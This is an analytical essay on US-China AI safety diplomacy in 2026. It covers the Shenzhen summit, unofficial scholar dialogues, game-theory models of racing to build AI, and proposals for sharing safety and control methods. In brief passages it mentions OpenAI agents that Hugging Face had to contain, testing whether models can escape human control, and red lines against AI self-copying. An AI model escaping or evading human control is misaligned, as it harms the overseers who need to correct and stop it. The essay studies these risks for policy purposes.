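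Help can also come from another country without an official arrangement. According to Xiao, Hugging Face reportedly used an open Chinese model made by Z.ai to help contain the OpenAI agents.

### Shenzhen and the November round

About a week before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said in a speech in New York that the meeting was meant to advance the new dialogue. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which relays a report in The Hindu, adds that the two sides planned to exchange practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. That plan went further than the September texts, in which the two governments promised only to discuss risks and benefits. Comparing testing methods would be useful even if it led to no agreement, because neither government can judge the other's safety claims without knowing what its testers look for.

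At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, which lasted about an hour, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times. Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

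The second version is much weaker. It would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a human had launched the operation, and it would not cover smaller operations. In both versions Bessent described a human as "involved", whereas the Lima statement was about human control. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not control it. But if the agreement covers conventional weapons, it goes well beyond the Lima statement, and negotiators could make it more precise.

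Trump's announcement was even vaguer. He told reporters that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", so he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". The American broadcaster NPR called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but it had no details.

It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Analysts had expected it during or around the Shenzhen summit, but AsiaOne and NPR reported no separate session and named no delegates or documents. Their reports appeared on 20 and 21 November, so officials could have met later in the month. The leaders' conversation may also have replaced the session. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, which deals with tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, The Straits Times reported.

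The leaders' next chance to settle any of this is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs may take up much of that meeting, because the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, and that both sides might want to start with something easy. Because the Treasury Secretary is in charge of both trade and AI, the AI talks have a senior sponsor who meets Chinese officials often, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips can also delay them more easily.

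### Unofficial talks

Scholars kept talking about AI while the two governments weren't meeting on it. Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The participants have published project reports and three reports on AI terminology. The terminology work seems useful, given the argument over "super intelligence" and the two meanings of the Chinese phrase for AGI.

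R. David Edelman of Brookings, who has taken part in the scholars' dialogue, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that it rests on "mutual interest" because the two governments don't trust each other. He says one of its main obstacles has been the political relationship, which proceeds separately from the scholars' discussions.

Other unofficial groups have reached similar conclusions. In October 2025, delegates to one dialogue agreed in a consensus text that AI brings "systemic risks that no single country can address alone" (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). The dialogue ended on the day Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Xiao adds that experts in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, another unofficial series, are already discussing many of the technical questions on her list. She concludes that the main obstacles are political.

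This is probably right about the subjects on which experts publish. It may be less true of an incident channel, because officials still have to set thresholds and decide what to keep secret. Scholars can draft those rules and test them in exercises, but they can't guarantee that a ministry will respond when contacted.

### Who can't easily take part

Some of the institutions best placed to do the technical work have few official ways to meet. The United States, Britain, Japan and others formed an international network of government AI safety institutes in 2024 without a Chinese member. American and Chinese testers therefore have no regular forum for comparing methods, although Bessent says he wants this.

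In 2025 the US Commerce Department also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List. (The academy is separate from BIGAI, Zhu Songchun's institute for general AI.) The listing restricts American exports to the academy. It doesn't forbid conversation, but exports can include technical information, so an American laboratory's lawyers may well advise its researchers to avoid contact with the academy.

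Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities for direct contact. She wants them to be able to meet online or in third countries without fearing that a frank technical discussion will damage their careers or make it harder to travel. China restricts contact as well, as Alibaba's ban on Claude shows, and both governments have legitimate secrets to protect. Even so, they could let their testers compare methods on public models, which would reveal little that either side doesn't already have.

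## Whether talk of a race makes cooperation harder

Critics of race framing often blame it for the lack of agreement between the United States and China on AI risk. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument in their 2018 paper "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks", treating the language of a race as a danger separate from an actual race. The two countries compete over chips, Taiwan and military power whether or not anyone calls it a race, so proof that their rivalry obstructs cooperation would not prove that race talk does.

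### How race talk might do harm

The simplest worry is that people who think they are in a race value speed over safety. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for research on controlling AI, and to draw money and staff away from it. Two of the same researchers argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if companies develop AI twice as fast, safety researchers get half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it, so they understand less at every level of capability. Safety tests also become much less useful, because finding that a model is dangerous helps little if nobody is willing to stop.

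Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the political form of this thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he describes it as the belief that every month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. One of his examples is Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which warned against both "excessive regulation" and authoritarian governments' use of AI. Abiri thinks this belief also reduces international agreements to declarations without force.

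Talk of a race can also make sharing information look disloyal. Someone who works out how to test whether a model can escape human control may learn something about building one that can, so an official who sends the test to Beijing risks being accused of helping a rival. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make joint safety research much harder and to encourage secrecy. Secrecy would weaken public debate at home because voters can't discuss dangers that developers hide.

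Talk of a race may weaken the influence of advocates of restraint in their own country. A Chinese scientist who wants mandatory testing has to persuade officials that China can safely accept the delay, and opponents can quote Washington's announcements that it is racing for dominance. An American scientist has the same problem when Xi talks about seizing the commanding heights.

Finally, talk of a race may start one if each government acts on what the other says. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, write that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it could cut corners on safety, merge the industry around one national champion, or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. It could also build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts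 much faster than the United States could. Americans who saw it would probably conclude that China had been racing all along.

### A model of teams that cut safety to win

A team can have good reason to cut back on safety even if it badly wants to avoid a disaster. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016) with a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses how careful to be, *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity and also runs from 0 to 1.

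Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The follower can win only by being less careful than the leader by slightly more than *d*, which gives it a score of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it scores (1 − *e*)*s*. Undercutting therefore pays whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. To avoid losing, the leader has to choose

*s* = *d*/*e*

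or full safety, if *d*/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is only half as great, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 percent.

In this model, race talk would do harm through *e*, by making each side mind losing more. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials who find falling behind a rival unacceptable might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Camp framing could have the same effect, perhaps more strongly, because it gives people a reason to hate the other side's victory even if they would survive it.

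Knowing a rival's capabilities can also raise the danger. In a hypothetical race between two complete enemies whose capabilities could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither knows any capability, even its own, because both do best by being fully careful. If each learns only its own capability, the average risk is about 33 percent. If each also learns the other's, it rises to about 42 percent. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win it the race, and usually it wouldn't. But if two teams know they are almost level, both have to cut safety to almost nothing.

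This result is uncomfortable for anyone who publishes estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models. But the model assumes that there is a single winner, that the teams make no promises to each other, and that caution always slows a team down. It also covers only information about capabilities. Information about how a developer tests its AI models for danger is different, and might reassure a rival. The model also doesn't show that speeches create enmity, because the modeller chooses the value of *e*.

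### Which numbers decide the payoff table

*Against racing to AGI* uses a simpler game, in which two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. It starts with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, then changes one kind of payoff at each stage. The table shows one country's payoffs, and the other country's are the same.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
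|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be better off if they both held back than if they both raced, but each does better by racing, no matter what the other does. The last row is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan. Here, each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so.

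The authors say that only the order of the numbers matters, not their size. So the risks of catastrophe don't change a country's best choice in the second row. They make a mutual race worse, but 1 is still better than 0, so a country that expects its rival to race should race too. The third row doesn't change the advice much either. The authors write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but a country still never does worse by racing than by not racing, and it does better if its rival races.

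The conclusion therefore depends on raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The paper justifies the increase by the benefits of cooperation, including a lower risk of war, and by the possibility that deterrence would limit the other dangers. Some of these benefits require an agreement that both sides can check and enforce. The last row therefore compares racing with cooperation that already works, which leaves out the hard part of getting it to work.

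The authors could have reached a stag hunt with a weaker assumption. They lower the payoff for racing alone only because they doubt that the winner could dominate, but a country that races alone might also lose control of its AI. If that risk reduced the payoff from 3 to 2, mutual restraint would be the better choice even at its original value of 3.

The gap between 0 and 1 matters even more. Holding back while the other country races scores 0 because the rival might come to dominate, and a mutual race scores 1. The paper admits in a footnote that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If the mutual race scored below 0 in the last row, each country should hold back even if it was sure the other would race. People who disagree about racing often disagree about which of these outcomes is worse, and game theory can't settle that.

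The table also shows when race talk could matter. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country should race whatever it expects its rival to do, but in a stag hunt its best choice depends on that expectation. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the payoffs in the last row give an average of 5*p* for holding back and 1 + 2*p* for racing, so holding back is better when *p* is more than one third. A speech that lowered *p* from a half to a quarter would therefore change the country's best choice from holding back to racing. If mutual restraint were worth only 3.5, *p* would have to exceed two thirds, and a country would be much easier to frighten into racing.

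### What happened in Shanghai and Washington

The best evidence that race talk weakens advocates of restraint is an anecdote. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. But this is a second-hand account of what one unnamed person said, and it appeared in an article whose author had co-written a paper making the same case. The participant may also have wanted the Americans in the room to feel responsible.

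If these advocates lost standing, they don't seem to have lost it for long. Two days after the American plan came out, Chinese and foreign scientists met in Shanghai to discuss deception by AI systems. Premier Li Qiang opened the main conference the next day, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the event as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues. A year later, according to Tsinghua CISS, Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his conference speech to AI safety. The advocates might have achieved more without the plan, but we can't observe that.

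Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) included "hawkish attitudes in both countries" among the difficulties facing a new Chinese network of AI safety institutions. They gave equal prominence to the Trump administration's preference for talking about AI's opportunities. They also thought China might have limited motivation to address catastrophic risks, because its leaders' immediate priority was economic growth. The last two difficulties would remain even if everyone stopped talking about a race.

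Politicians in Washington can be attacked for meeting Chinese scientists, as Senator Bernie Sanders was after his April 2026 panel. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, the Meta-funded group that had run advertisements about the race, claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to turn Americans against data centres and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it". Such attacks might well deter a less secure politician from holding a similar panel.

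Treasury Secretary Bessent joined the criticism, yet the following week The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official AI talks, which he would lead. The administration evidently accepted contact with China when it controlled that contact. Sanders's views on data centres would also have drawn attacks without any talk of a race. The episode is stronger evidence that people can use the race framing as a convenient accusation than that the framing determines who may talk to whom.

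Opinion surveys could provide stronger evidence if researchers described the same facts to some respondents as a race and to others in neutral terms. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) doesn't do this, but its comparison of countries is suggestive. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national approaches to regulating AI, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. Years of hearing about a race might explain why China and the United States differ from the other countries, but so might their large AI industries and lesser need for rules made elsewhere.

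### Agreement while the race talk continued

The events of 2026 show that leaders' talk of a race does not prevent all agreement between their governments. In mid-September Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). By the end of the month his administration had agreed to a regular dialogue with Beijing and a channel for reporting incidents. In November he repeated the slogan a day after announcing joint guardrails with Xi.

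The events are consistent with a weaker claim, that race talk makes agreements later, narrower or vaguer than they would otherwise be. Talks and a hotline don't slow either country's AI development. The mechanisms above would most hinder an agreement that slowed development or revealed how a company's best models work, and the two governments haven't attempted one.

Other causes could have produced the dialogue despite the race talk:

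- **Shared incidents.** VOA presents the Hugging Face and Australian breaches as examples of the risk that the new channel is meant to address. But the Hugging Face attack came in July, and Trump and Xi had already agreed to talks in May. Incidents therefore explain the channel better than they explain the dialogue.
- **Leaders' bargaining.** In April 2025, Brundage and Werner predicted that Trump's taste for deals might make agreement on AI safety easier, since he looked for shared interests rather than shared values. They also thought cooperation would become easier if Washington cared less about upholding a liberal international order, a long-standing source of friction with Beijing.
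- **Trade.** Officials discussed AI in September as part of trade consultations, and both leaders wanted a successful summit. An AI dialogue was a cheap result to announce.
- **Worries at home.** Tsinghua CISS notes that in June the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. On the Chinese side, Xiaomeng Lu argued in DigiChina's forum that leaders took more interest in safety as their models neared the frontier. Each government may simply have come to fear the technology more.

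Brundage and Werner's prediction fits what happened best, since they made it more than a year before the talks. It also suggests that camp framing may obstruct agreement more than race framing does, because a government can more easily live with a rival that wants to win than with one that wants to replace it. The Biden administration talked more about democratic values and obtained one round of AI talks and a statement on nuclear weapons. Trump talks constantly about winning but rarely about changing how China is governed, and he has obtained a regular dialogue. Two administrations are far too few to prove this, and AI was also much more alarming in 2026 than in 2024, which could explain the different results.

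Yaqi Li, a recent graduate, argues in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* that joint research on governing AI increased while official policy became more competitive. In March 2024, scientists from both countries agreed on red lines for AI development, including that no system should copy itself without human approval. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed a list of safety research priorities in Singapore. Private foundations pay for much of this work, so it doesn't stop when a government loses interest, which Li says happened to cooperation on climate change.

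Li's examples show that these channels survived, but a list of meetings can't show whether overall contact grew. Xiao Qian says that ordinary contact between American and Chinese researchers has declined. Li also admits that the results of the dialogues rarely reach policymakers. In Washington, the people who attend them mostly don't mix with the people who brief Congress. There is also no official process for bringing the glossary of AI terms that Brookings and Tsinghua produced together into American technical standards. Talk of a race may therefore do more to keep officials from using what experts agree on than to keep the experts from agreeing.

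The prediction that the race will become real has held up worst so far. American officials and companies have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, but by autumn 2026 Beijing still hadn't organised a push to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues suggest a possible reason in their discussion of the risk of war. They argue that superintelligence is still a theory, and that leaders without experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. If so, Chinese leaders may have ignored the talk of a race because they didn't believe in superintelligence. That could change quickly if AI unmistakably began to improve itself.

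Beijing has reacted much more visibly to what Washington does than to what it says. It has spent heavily on its own chips because export controls threatened its supply. A column in Jewish World Review reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The columnist traces this fear to Washington's use of "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls. If that is right, softer language alone would do very little to reassure Beijing, though harsh language may still make it more likely to assume the worst about an ambiguous American action.

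### What rivals can do without trusting each other

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". He accepts that the two countries are in an accelerating race and doubts that they can reach binding agreements with real force. But he argues that each country has selfish reasons to make its own AI safer, whatever the other does, so they can act separately and use talks to warn each other about new threats and share methods of testing for them.

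His rule for deciding what to share is a practical answer to the charge of disloyalty. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he writes, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Officials would have trouble measuring either number, but the principle lets them weigh safety gains against capability gains instead of asking only whether a technique helps China at all. When technical details are too risky to share, he proposes that the two sides discuss their general approach to testing.

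Both countries have knowledge to share. American researchers have more experience with the safety of frontier models, although China's research is growing. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 large language models and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system in which companies must register and test their models. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from this system without copying its censorship.

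He also wants each side to know more about the other's precautions, because leaders who know nothing about them will assume that the rival has abandoned safety. In the payoff game, such knowledge would raise *p*, the probability that a country assigns to its rival's restraint. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result is a reason to be careful about what the two sides share, since details of tests can reveal how capable a model is. Sheehan expects the Americans to notice, during a long technical conversation, whether the Chinese officials have thought seriously about a risk, though he doesn't expect them to believe Chinese assurances.

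He would refuse to loosen export controls in exchange for safety measures, and says Washington should walk away if looser controls are all Beijing wants. He argues that a government that adopts safety rules only as a concession will apply them half-heartedly. This is persuasive for work that needs enthusiasm, such as research, but less so for a limit that an outsider could measure, since a country can keep to such a limit without believing in it.

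Working in parallel is limited to the precautions each country would take anyway. If a precaution would delay progress by months, a government that thinks it is in a race will want the other government to accept the same delay. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough.

Rendall and colleagues argue that countries should give away methods for controlling AI. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each gains if the other adopts a method that works. As a precedent, they cite the United States sharing information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison holds best for methods that, like these devices, add control without adding power. It is weaker for a technique that makes AI follow instructions more reliably, because that would also make the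 AI more useful to an army.

Brundage and Werner want precautions that slow a country down to rest on commitments that each side can verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Their model is the Joint Verification Experiment, a Cold War exercise in checking compliance with nuclear treaties. They suggest that Washington meanwhile spend money on security work that benefits everyone, such as repairing flaws in widely used open-source software. It could do this without Beijing's agreement, and the repairs would protect American networks too.

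Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose something much harsher, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each country would threaten to sabotage any attempt by the other to build superintelligence, with hidden interference or cyberattacks at first and missiles as a last resort. Rivals wouldn't need to trust each other for this to work, but they would have to believe the threat. *Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to doubt that it would last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, leaving fewer obvious targets, and a mistaken belief about what a rival's data centre was doing could start a war. The paper leaves open whether deterrence is worth trying, but suggests it might buy time for cooperation.

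Chris McGuire expects less from cooperation than any of these writers. He thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what it can achieve, though dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. He attributes this limit to how close the competition is, not to how people describe it. If he is right, no longer calling it a race would do little to help cooperation.

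The Shenzhen summit was an early test of his view. If Trump and Xi agreed there that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI, they went further than their governments had in September, even though Trump was still talking about winning. But the evidence for that agreement is Bessent's descriptions of it, and until the two governments publish a text, McGuire's estimate of the limit could still be right.
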